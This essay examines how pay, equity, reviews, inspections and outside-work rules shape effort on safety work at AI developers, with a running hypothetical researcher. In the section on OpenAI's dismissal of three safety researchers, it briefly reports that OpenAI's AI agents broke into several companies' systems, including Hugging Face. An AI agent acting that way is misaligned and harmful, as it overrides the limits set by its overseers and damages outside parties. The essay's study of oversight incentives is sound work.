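For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers advised against it. The interviewees described companies organised around product launches and a few key figures, such as revenue or monthly users. One, called Dave in the study, said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly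 goals will get in the way". Promotions depended on those figures and on meeting launch dates, so a careful check that delayed a product could harm the career of whoever insisted on it.

Some companies would accept a safeguard only if staff could prove its value. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that lacking a safeguard would cost more money than having one. He didn't think he had seen anyone find such evidence. Ruth would have the same difficulty. Even ten launches would hardly show whether her search had been thorough, so if her employer rewarded only searches with a proven benefit, it would reward almost none of them.

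Engineers also wanted a number to aim for. When ethics staff recommended tools that show how well a model works for different groups of people, some engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer, and if Ruth gave them a number anyway, they would have a reason to reach it and then stop.

Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse. James had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues stress that staff lose useful contacts and knowledge in reorganisations. Reorganisations probably also weaken subjective evaluation, because a manager who arrived last month can look up launch dates but can't know who reviewed colleagues' work carefully in the spring.

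Dave started the AI ethics work at his company and eventually left. He expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would have to be the one to expose it, and he saw no protection for himself. He is one of the few interviewees who describe a company losing someone who did this work, although we don't know whether anyone replaced him.

Both studies mainly cover large technology companies before the current boom in AI, and much of the work they describe was about fairness. Ruth has an official safety job, and some AI developers emphasise safety when recruiting. The interviews are better evidence of how launches and headline figures can take priority over other work than of how often this happens at AI developers today.

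### What has changed since, and what nobody has asked

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In some studies, people said their colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with more time, money and staff. This is effort substitution on a larger scale than Ruth's afternoons, because a person who changes projects moves all of her hours. If those who care most about rewards leave first, the remaining safety team can be more committed but still do less work.

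More companies now have dedicated roles for this work, and some judge staff partly on documentation, such as written records of how a model behaves. People usually used to write such records on their own initiative. The change could help Ruth if an account of her search counts as documentation. But it also gives her another measured task beside the benchmark, and she could meet her target with neat descriptions of easy searches. Staff in some of the studies similarly worried that documentation would become a box-ticking exercise.

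The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two were controlled experiments. Because so many interview studies agree, we can be fairly confident that the perception is common, at least in the American and European companies that most of them covered. But more interviews wouldn't show how many hours of checking were lost because of a bonus or a launch date.

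Staff at AI developers have made similar complaints more recently. In videos by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, staff said that the companies celebrate people who build models more than those who urge caution, Reuters reported in September 2026. Although celebration is separate from pay, it can affect whom managers remember when they decide promotions. The difference also follows from the nature of the work, since releasing a model creates an occasion to celebrate and preventing a bad launch doesn't.

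We can't estimate how common this view is from people who chose to appear in a video. Suppose that 10% of staff think their company undervalues caution and that 10% of those critics would say so on camera, while only 1% of other staff would appear. More than half of the people on camera would then be critics, although critics make up only 10% of staff. Critics can also be underrepresented, because confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal may silence those with the most serious complaints.

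No known survey asks AI developers' staff whether safety work counts towards promotion, how much time they get for it or how performance reviews treat it. A survey of a representative sample would help. The closest is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says it covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and where people can take them. The answers may reveal a lot about raising doubts, but probably much less about searching and checking.

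### Money, mission and the job interview

Fixed pay relies on baseline effort, so it matters why people took the job. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about new staff coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. The report relied on one unnamed source and didn't include how many people he had in mind or why he thought so.

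The remark drew some mockery. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* cited the engineer Gergely Orosz, who pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company. High pay attracts people who want it without driving away those who care about safety, and the same person can want both. Axios also reported that leading researchers care about computing power and having a say in what their company builds. A researcher who joined for the computing power may be less inclined to read logs without extra pay than one who joined to prevent accidents, even if neither cares much about money.

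Anthropic tries to learn about candidates' motives in a "culture interview". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A user of Blind, an anonymous workplace site, wrote that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

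If that impression was right, the question is a weak test, because a candidate who cares only about money can give the answer the interviewer wants. Some candidates for jobs at AI companies spend thousands of dollars on coaching and practice interviews, which makes this easier. The company also asks candidates how they handled a moral dilemma in the past, and a convincing answer to that is probably harder to invent.

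Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay with candidates, Axios reported. This may limit one effect of competition that Bénabou and Tirole warned about, since a candidate can't use a list of measured achievements to bargain for a larger offer. But we can't tell from this how the company sizes its offers or later grants.

Amodei has also said that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, in the hope that those companies will copy it. But new recruits have reason to give their chief executive a flattering explanation, and Anthropic offers so much equity that it is hard to tell how many would have joined for the practice alone.

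### Cash or equity for people who judge risk

The losses a person is willing to accept are better evidence of her convictions than her statements in an interview. This idea is central to a dispute over whether staff who assess risk should hold shares in their employer.

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued in September 2024 that employees who decide whether a new AI model is safe to release should be paid in cash instead of equity. He wrote that these employees, like nearly everyone at AI companies, received much of their pay in equity. The equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone who warned of a danger could lose a great deal of money. Cash pay, he argued, would remove this conflict of interest.

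Scholl was mainly concerned with what people report, but the conflict could also affect how hard they look for faults. Ruth, for example, stood to lose $500,000 if she found a fault that delayed a launch. She might never hide a fault, yet spend less time on the part of the system where one would be most expensive. Paying her in cash would remove that reason to look elsewhere, but it wouldn't reward her for looking harder.

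One reply to Scholl was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else, because a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Colleagues may also accept an expensive decision more readily from someone who shares the loss than from someone they see as an outsider.

A made-up example shows when this reply would be right. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a serious fault, and evaluators paid in cash warn readily, while those with equity warn only when nearly sure.

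| | Cash | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 faulty models | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms about the 90 sound models | 18 | 2 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 33% | 71% |
| Faulty models that get no warning | 1 | 5 |

If executives delay a launch after every warning, paying evaluators in cash is safer than paying them in equity, because executives stop nine faulty models instead of five. But if executives act only on warnings that are more likely to be right than wrong, they ignore every warning from evaluators paid in cash and stop no faulty models, while they still stop five under equity. The choice therefore depends on whether a company's bigger problem is evaluators who keep quiet or executives who don't listen. The absence of a warning is also less reassuring under equity, since about 5% of the models without one have a serious fault, compared with about 1% under cash.

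The example assumes that equity makes people more careful about false alarms. It might instead lead them to give fewer warnings without being right more often. A warning also costs an evaluator little in share value if executives ignore it and the public never hears about it.

Supporters of cash pay answered that a company's response to a warning shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money she could lose. Ideally, the company would decide in advance what to do at each level of risk. The person who had raised the point about costly warnings agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that well. He still thought that in practice companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

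One participant estimated that replacing equity with cash for 1,000 engineers would cost around $600 million a year, but only a small part of the staff judge risk. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, replacing it for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is a harder problem than the cost. If only the advisers receive cash, the executives who read their warnings would still have a conflict of interest. The special pay would also make it harder for researchers to move in and out of evaluation work.

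Employees paid only in cash can still lose money by speaking up, because they can lose their salary. Suppose Ruth receives $2.5 million in shares each year on top of her $350,000 salary, and her employer replaces the shares with the same amount of cash. She then loses nothing if the share price falls. But if a warning raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, it still costs her an average of $142,500 for each further year she would have stayed, the same as when she was paid partly in shares.

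Shares can also give an employer leverage over former employees. OpenAI once required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The policy became public in May 2024, and the company has since dropped it, according to The Information. An employer would find it much harder to take back salary it had already paid.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to accept equity when he went to work at Anthropic. He agreed that equity could bias safety evaluations, and that what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He still planned to accept it for the time being, provided he stayed long enough for it to vest. One reason was the amount he could give away. He also gave personal reasons, including security, the freedom to choose or fund his own work later, and help for his family. He said he would keep discussing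 the question and might give up the equity if his role or his view of the conflict changed.

Carlsmith also distinguished several policies. A company could pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash at the same total value. It could also withhold equity from safety staff without replacing its value, or others could press them to turn it down. Either of the last two would make safety jobs less attractive to able researchers who care about both safety and money.

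His decision is therefore a weak argument against Scholl's proposal to give safety staff cash instead of shares. Ruth would lose $2.5 million a year if she turned down her shares on her own, but she would lose no expected pay under Scholl's plan. Carlsmith's plan to reconsider also has a weakness, because he would be judging whether the equity had biased him while he still had it or expected to receive it. He acknowledged that the conflict would remain in the meantime.

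### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, two months before any of it vested. He wrote publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* in an interview about his departure that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety, particularly Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares.

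Coxon left two months before he would have earned his first shares, although he could have waited and then given the same warning. His leaving early is good evidence that he was sincere. His OpenAI shares could also lose value if people took his warning about the whole industry seriously. But his forecast could still be wrong, and people who sincerely disagree with him may have stayed.

The case is less informative about safety work inside Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would later lead it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He did not claim that colleagues had already neglected their searches because of their shares.

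We also can't tell how many people had similar doubts and waited. Someone who stays until her shares vest and then resigns for "personal reasons" looks like any other departing employee. A six-month wait for vesting makes an early resignation stronger evidence of concern, but it also gives people a reason to stay. OpenAI's plan to drop its wait should make it easier for new staff to leave over safety, though their departures would then be weaker evidence of how strongly they felt.

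### Staff who raise concerns

Most people who have doubts don't resign, and many may not know what else they can do. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch, reports results from an earlier AIWI survey of insiders at leading AI developers. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and none was confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower support group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the results may not apply to staff in general.

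About half the respondents also doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. This is a serious problem for unmeasured work because even Ruth may not be able to tell whether an odd result matters. If raising a false alarm could harm her career, she has a reason to drop the doubtful cases, even though some of them may be the failures that nobody has thought of yet.

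The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described his time as an outside member of OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, a group that tests a model by trying to make it misbehave. He thought the project was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and eventually took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He says OpenAI dismissed him from the programme as a result. If so, a company can end an outsider's access even when it has no salary or shares to take away.

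Since then, AIWI has collected 22 cases of people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies. Insiders remained anonymous in 16 of them, which concerned Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between March 2025 and February 2026. Anonymity protects people from dismissal, but future employers then can't give them credit for courage or good judgement. Speaking up therefore doesn't help their careers, even if their warning turns out to be correct.

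According to AIWI, three of the six people whose names are public founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. One still works for the company where they raised concerns, and another won legal vindication but can't find work. Speaking up doesn't always end a career, but six cases are too few to estimate the risk. A collection like this also misses people whose managers listened and fixed the problem, since they had no reason to go to a journalist.

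Staff can reduce the risk of speaking out by acting together. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, recounts that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. Many of them probably held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, which suggests that owning equity doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. But one signature among a thousand hardly affects a share price and is unlikely to lead to dismissal, while a researcher who objects alone to a particular launch lacks that protection.

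### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. The dispute that followed was partly about how much safety staff may share with outside evaluators. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had broken into the computer systems of several companies, including the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation.

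The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons for the dismissals:

| | Account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets. |
| Wang | OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. |
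| OpenAI | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and the breaches went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It does not dismiss people for raising concerns. |

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment to NPR. Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a researcher might share something he shouldn't have while doing work his employer had asked him to do.

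The Associated Press reported Korbak's remark that talking to METR was the job. He wasn't working privately for METR, so the case is not evidence about the effects of outside roles like Ruth's Fridays. The question was where his duty to inform the evaluators ended and his duty of confidentiality began.

This boundary matters for unmeasured work, such as volunteering to an evaluator that a log is incomplete or suggesting a better question. A researcher who says too much could lose her job. If she says too little, the evaluator may learn less, but her manager will probably never find out and may even think her discreet. A careful person who doesn't know where the boundary lies will therefore stay well inside it. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were already discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly, but no one has measured whether staff now tell outside evaluators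 less.

Ruth would be in a weaker position than Korbak. Her employer permitted her work at the non-profit but didn't invite the non-profit to inspect its records, so she couldn't say that a conversation there was part of her job. After news of the dismissals, she might avoid even general questions about testing methods on her Fridays, which would make her less useful to the non-profit but wouldn't harm her search. Her employer would lose more if she also avoided projects with outside evaluators during the rest of the week.

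## Ways employers reward unmeasured work and limit outside roles

Ruth's employer can't write a contract that pays her for a thorough search, but her manager can promise to judge the search at the end of the year and reward her if it was good. In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, promises of this kind worked far better than piece rates, though nobody could enforce them. The employer saves money whenever it breaks such a promise, so Ruth needs some reason to believe the employer will keep it.

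### When staff can believe a promised bonus

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, asked when an employer will keep a promise that no court could enforce. In their model, a worker's contribution in each period is worth either 1 or nothing to the employer. Both sides can see which it was, but neither could prove it to an outsider. The employer promises a bonus b for a valuable contribution. If it doesn't pay, it keeps b today, but the worker never trusts it again and it loses all later profit from employing her. It therefore pays only if

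V(b) ≥ rb

where V(b) is the employer's profit per period from keeping the promise and r is the rate at which it discounts future profit. An employer with a high r cares little about next year.

In the 1993 working paper, Baker and colleagues give an example in which the ideal bonus is 1. Workers can believe a promise to pay the full bonus when the discount rate is 5%, but only about 0.89 at 7% and no bonus at 10%. The table applies the same formula to a 6% rate and to a worker with a better offer elsewhere.

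| Discount rate | Largest believable bonus, outside wage 0.02 | Largest believable bonus, outside wage 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 6% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 7% | 0.89 | None |
| 10% | None | None |

When a worker gets a better outside offer, her employer must pay her more to keep her. The employer then earns less from her work and has less to lose if she leaves over a broken promise, so its promise to reward unmeasured work becomes less credible. Competition for researchers may therefore weaken such promises at AI developers. But an employer still has a strong reason to keep its word to a researcher whose work is worth far more than her pay.

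An employer's promises are also less believable when the arrangement may end. If there is a 5% chance of that in each period, an employer with a 5% discount rate behaves as though the rate were 10.5%, and no bonus in the example is believable. One worker's departure needn't weaken the promises if the next worker hears how the employer treated her. But this is hard to learn when safety work is confidential. If Ruth gets no bonus, her colleagues can't tell whether her employer cheated her or her search was poor, so breaking the promise may do little harm to the employer's reputation.

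Better measurement of other work can also undermine the promise to reward unmeasured work. If the count of finished test suites captured nearly everything that mattered, an employer that had lost its staff's trust could still manage well by paying bonuses for suites, so it would have little reason to honour a promise about anything else. If a bonus for suites would be too distorting to use alone, a somewhat better measure has the opposite effect. It makes the whole arrangement more valuable, so the employer can credibly promise a larger bonus for the rest of the work. Which case applies to Ruth depends on how much her employer would lose if she only built benchmarks. *Performance Measure Congruity* adapts the model to jobs with several tasks and also concludes that subjective rewards are not always credible.

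Lincoln Electric, a well-known and successful American maker of welding equipment founded in 1895, pays piece rates, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus for cooperation, innovation, dependability and other qualities that managers judge for themselves. Baker and colleagues describe how the company drove General Electric out of the arc-welder market, though we can't tell from one company's success how much the bonus contributed. Lincoln's managers could also watch people at work and inspect what they made. Ruth's manager can't do that with her search, so he could keep his promise and still reward the wrong person.

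### Security in Microsoft's pay and performance reviews

Microsoft has tried to reward unmeasured work on a large scale to improve its computer security. Security resembles safety work because success mostly means that nothing happens. Chinese and Russian hackers had broken into Microsoft's systems, and in April 2024 a US government review board called its security culture inadequate. A month later, Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* (2024) that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones.

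In August 2024 the company also made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review. Employees set their own security goals and discuss them with their managers, usually two or three times a year. GeekWire reported that reviews affect bonuses but that Microsoft did not say how much the new priority would count. Chief executive Satya Nadella had already told staff to "do security" if it conflicted with another goal, such as releasing a new feature.

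Nadella asked the board to cut his pay for that year by about $5 million to acknowledge his responsibility for security, according to Portfolio's *Túl sokat keresett a Microsoft-vezér, azt kérte, hogy csökkentsék a fizetését* (2024). His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million.

According to Microsoft's report to shareholders for the year to June 2025, security counted for 10% of Nadella's annual cash bonus under the new rule. The bonus had a target of $7.5 million, and Microsoft gave him a security score of 140 out of 200, which was worth $1.05 million. His share award had a target of $50 million and depended on four kinds of revenue growth and on Microsoft's share price relative to other large companies, but not on any measure of security. With his $2.5 million salary, his target pay was $60 million, so the security score determined about 1.25% of it.

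Nadella's pay fell from $96.5 million to $90.6 million the following year because of weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, according to *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026). But his cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* The fall in his total pay was nearly four times the $1.5 million that a perfect security score could have earned him in 2025. A serious break-in could also cost him money by driving away customers and lowering the share price, so the score understates his financial interest in security. Still, the score does little to offset the rewards for growth.

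Most of the achievements that the board credited to Nadella were efforts rather than outcomes, such as the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, a new programme with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Similarly, Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that every employee's review now included the security priority and that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security academy. Neither figure shows whether break-ins became rarer. Even if break-ins did become rarer, we couldn't attribute that to the change in pay, because Microsoft moved so many engineers to security at about the same time.

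The change to ordinary performance reviews is more relevant to Ruth than the chief executive's bonus. If her employer copied it, her manager would have to ask about her search, and she could use the review to describe weeks in which she found nothing. However, people who write their own goals have a reason to choose ones they can easily show they met, such as finishing a course, though the personnel chief who introduced the priority at Microsoft insisted that it was not a box-ticking exercise.

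### Random inspections

An employer that can't watch all of someone's work can still inspect a small part of it. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study when such inspections make people take a safety precaution that takes effort. In their model, a regulator or customer pays companies, but the same reasoning can apply to an employer and its staff.

Suppose Ruth gets $20,000 for signing off an evaluation. A proper check takes effort she values at $1,000, and skipping it creates a 1% risk of a failure that everyone would see. She gets nothing if the failure happens or if an inspector finds that she skipped the check. Without inspections, skipping costs her only $200 on average, so she skips. Her employer can make the check worthwhile for her by inspecting a little over 4% of evaluations. If it pays her $40,000, it needs to inspect only about 1.5% of them.

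The employer could also rely on pay alone, but it would have to offer her $100,000. If the evaluation is worth less than that to the employer, no share of its value is large enough to make her careful. Fallah and Jordan prove more generally that when harm is rare enough, a payment proportional to results can't sustain safe conduct without inspections, however generous it is. This is another reason not to expect equity to make staff careful about very unlikely failures.

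Random inspections can make Ruth more careful even on a fixed salary with no bonus, because she could lose her job, which would cost her far more than $20,000. They can do this without giving her a reason to favour the benchmark, provided her employer would act on what an inspector found.

In the model, an inspection always reveals whether someone took the precaution. That is realistic for a rule such as repeating each test twice, but an experienced colleague might have to spend a day reading Ruth's logs to judge her search, and could still misjudge it. Fallah and Jordan find that as inspections become more expensive, the best policy is to inspect less and pay more. In one of their examples, the companies differ only in inspection cost, and the inspectors concentrate on those that are cheap to inspect and ignore many of the others. An AI developer with few inspectors could likewise end up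 checking benchmarks and ignoring the search. Staff might even gain by keeping untidy logs, which make inspections more expensive.

### Paying people to check what an AI has done

Careful review becomes harder to reward as the work under review gets better. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study people who check an AI's answers, for example by correcting its image labels. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts every answer without checking is nearly as accurate as a careful one, so payment for accuracy gives her little reason to check.

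In a simple version of their model, a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches each AI error with probability e, and the effort costs her ½e². Let p be the AI's error rate and R the payment for each correct item. More effort earns her money only when the AI is wrong, so she chooses

e = pR

To keep her effort at 0.8, the employer has to raise R proportionally as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, however complicated, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero.

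Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong answers in a small share, ρ, of the items and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each one she catches. Her effort is then ρb, which doesn't depend on how often the AI itself makes mistakes.

| AI's own error rate | Payment per correct item for effort of 0.8 | Bonus per planted error for effort of 0.8, with 5% of items planted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 16 |
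| 1% | 80 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 16 |

The bonuses cost the employer an average of only 0.64 per item because few items earn one. The full method also chooses which items to send for review. In experiments with data from an election survey and from protein research, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. But the reviewers were simulated, and their effort followed the model's assumptions, so the experiments test the statistical method and not how people react to planted errors.

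Staff at AI developers who review AI-written code face a similar problem, and the rise in code output at companies such as Anthropic gives them far more to review. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a serious error. Over 1,000 changes, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss 0.2 on average, compared with one for a reviewer who approves everything, so their manager could hardly tell them apart. Salaried reviewers aren't paid for each correct item, but this small difference also weakens any reward that depends on their record, including promotion.

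The model leaves out baseline effort, so it exaggerates the collapse in effort among people who take pride in their work. But pride alone may not keep someone attentive through hundreds of changes that all turn out to be fine.

An employer could plant errors in code by showing reviewers an old change with the bug it once contained. Yin and colleagues recommend using past mistakes because they are realistic and hard to spot without doing the check. The employer would have to keep the bug from reaching the product again. Reviewers might also concentrate on the small, local bugs that are easy to plant and think less about whether the whole design is safe, which brings back the multitask problem.

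### Pay that arrives late or that the employer can take back

Some harm appears only years after the work that caused it. A bank loan, for example, can look profitable until the borrower stops paying, and by then the banker may already have been paid a bonus for it. After the 2008 financial crisis, European Union rules made banks hold back for several years at least 40% of the bonuses of staff whose decisions carried large risks, and at least 60% of the largest bonuses. From 2015, British regulators also required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years.

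Microsoft has a policy of this sort, usually called a clawback, for its most senior leaders. The company can reclaim their incentive pay if it has to correct its published accounts, even if they did nothing wrong. It can also reclaim cash and shares that it awarded while an executive was committing a significant legal or compliance violation, knew about one or was wilfully blind to it. Including wilful blindness is useful because it removes part of the reward for choosing not to look. But the policy doesn't cover ordinary staff or an executive who approves in good faith a product that later proves dangerous.

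Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, which also delays pay but rewards people for staying. If an employee's careless check causes harm in the third year, her units normally keep vesting unless she loses her job. To make vesting a safety incentive, a developer would have to make the later shares depend on what had happened since the award.

Even then, the incentive would be weak for someone like Ruth. Suppose her employer holds back a $100,000 bonus and cancels it if a launch leads to a serious failure. In the earlier illustration, a thorough search cut the risk from 2% to 1%, so it would raise the expected value of her bonus by only $1,000 per launch. If half of all failures appeared after the holding period, the gain would be $500. An executive with $100 million at stake would have a financial incentive 1,000 times as large, which is a reason to apply delayed pay to the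 people who approve launches.

Delayed pay can also discourage honesty. If Ruth discovers this year that she missed a serious fault last year, reporting it could cost her the bonus. An employer could reduce this problem by letting people keep their pay when they report their own mistakes. Employers can also abuse the power to take money back, as OpenAI's former threat to cancel the vested equity of departing critics showed. A clawback for harm is safer for staff if someone other than their manager decides when to use it.

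### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of commitment

Universities have long had to decide how much outside work to allow salaried experts whose effort they can't measure. They distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of commitment. Under Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*, a conflict of interest arises when someone's financial or personal interests could affect, or appear to affect, their professional judgement. A conflict of commitment usually concerns time, and arises when outside work exceeds the permitted limit or interferes with the person's duties to the university.

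Ruth could have either problem without the other. Shares in a start-up that sells testing tools would take none of her time, and three unpaid days a week at the non-profit might never affect her judgement.

The table compares Stanford's main rules with the guidance that MIT (2025) gives its staff.

| | MIT | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20% of working time for faculty and senior researchers, 10% for principal researchers | Normally 13 days a quarter for faculty |
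| Prior approval | A supervisor must approve outside work by other research staff | Needed for most board and scientific advisory roles, for faculty consulting that overlaps substantially with university work, and for all consulting by academic staff |
| Disclosure | Within 30 days of starting, with a yearly update | When hired, at least once a year, and before starting work that needs approval |
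| Other limits | No executive titles at outside organisations, and no part in outside boards' decisions that affect MIT | A plan for managing each conflict |

Ruth's alternate Fridays take a tenth of her working days, or six or seven days a quarter, so they would be within all of these limits. Limits of this size are consistent with the Spanish evidence on heavy consulting, though we can't tell from it whether 20% is the right limit. A limit that relies on people's own reports of their time is also hard to enforce.

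MIT also requires outside work to be separate from a person's university research. For example, someone who studies one way of delivering a drug should consult on a different one. This helps establish who owns an idea and keeps confidential information separate. But the same rule might prevent Ruth from working for the non-profit, because she searches for failures in both jobs. She would then have to advise on something that taught her much less for her main job. An AI developer that allows outside work because its staff learn from it should be careful about copying this rule.

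MIT staff must disclose related outside work whether or not it is paid. Stanford doesn't count work for American charities and public bodies as consulting if it pays no more than a modest fee, and faculty don't have to include it in their regular disclosures. This exemption makes sense for conflicts of interest, since little money is at stake, but less sense for conflicts of commitment. An employer that applied it to someone in Dan Hendrycks's position, with a token salary for the outside role, could overlook the time he gave to that role.

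### Rules for AI developers and the organisations that test their models

Companies tend to worry more about rivals than about hours. In its public code of conduct, Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, has long asked employees to avoid jobs, advisory positions and board seats with competitors or business partners where the role could influence their judgement. It also asks them to tell a manager before joining an outside company's board. This part of the code doesn't limit days or hours. A Google employee with Ruth's arrangement would have to consider whether the non-profit was a business partner, but the rule wouldn't stop her from spending every evening on its work.

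Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes how an outside evaluator limits its own conflicts of interest. Apollo tests AI models for developers, who usually pay it a market price. It refuses any work where the payment depends on the result, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating that developer's models.

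A fee that doesn't depend on the result works like Ruth's fixed salary. Apollo earns the same whether it finds ten faults or none, so it has no immediate financial reason to please the developer. But it may hope for another contract, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time. The fixed fee also doesn't reward extra searching, so the quality of the evaluation depends on the evaluators' baseline effort and their reputation with other clients.

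Apollo's rule about financial interests would be hard to apply inside a developer. Nearly all of Ruth's colleagues own shares in the company whose models they test, so a strict rule would leave almost nobody to do the testing. The company could pay a few evaluators in cash instead of shares, or rely more on outside organisations. Those organisations may have to keep former developer staff away from their old employer's models until they sell their shares, even though these people know best where to look.
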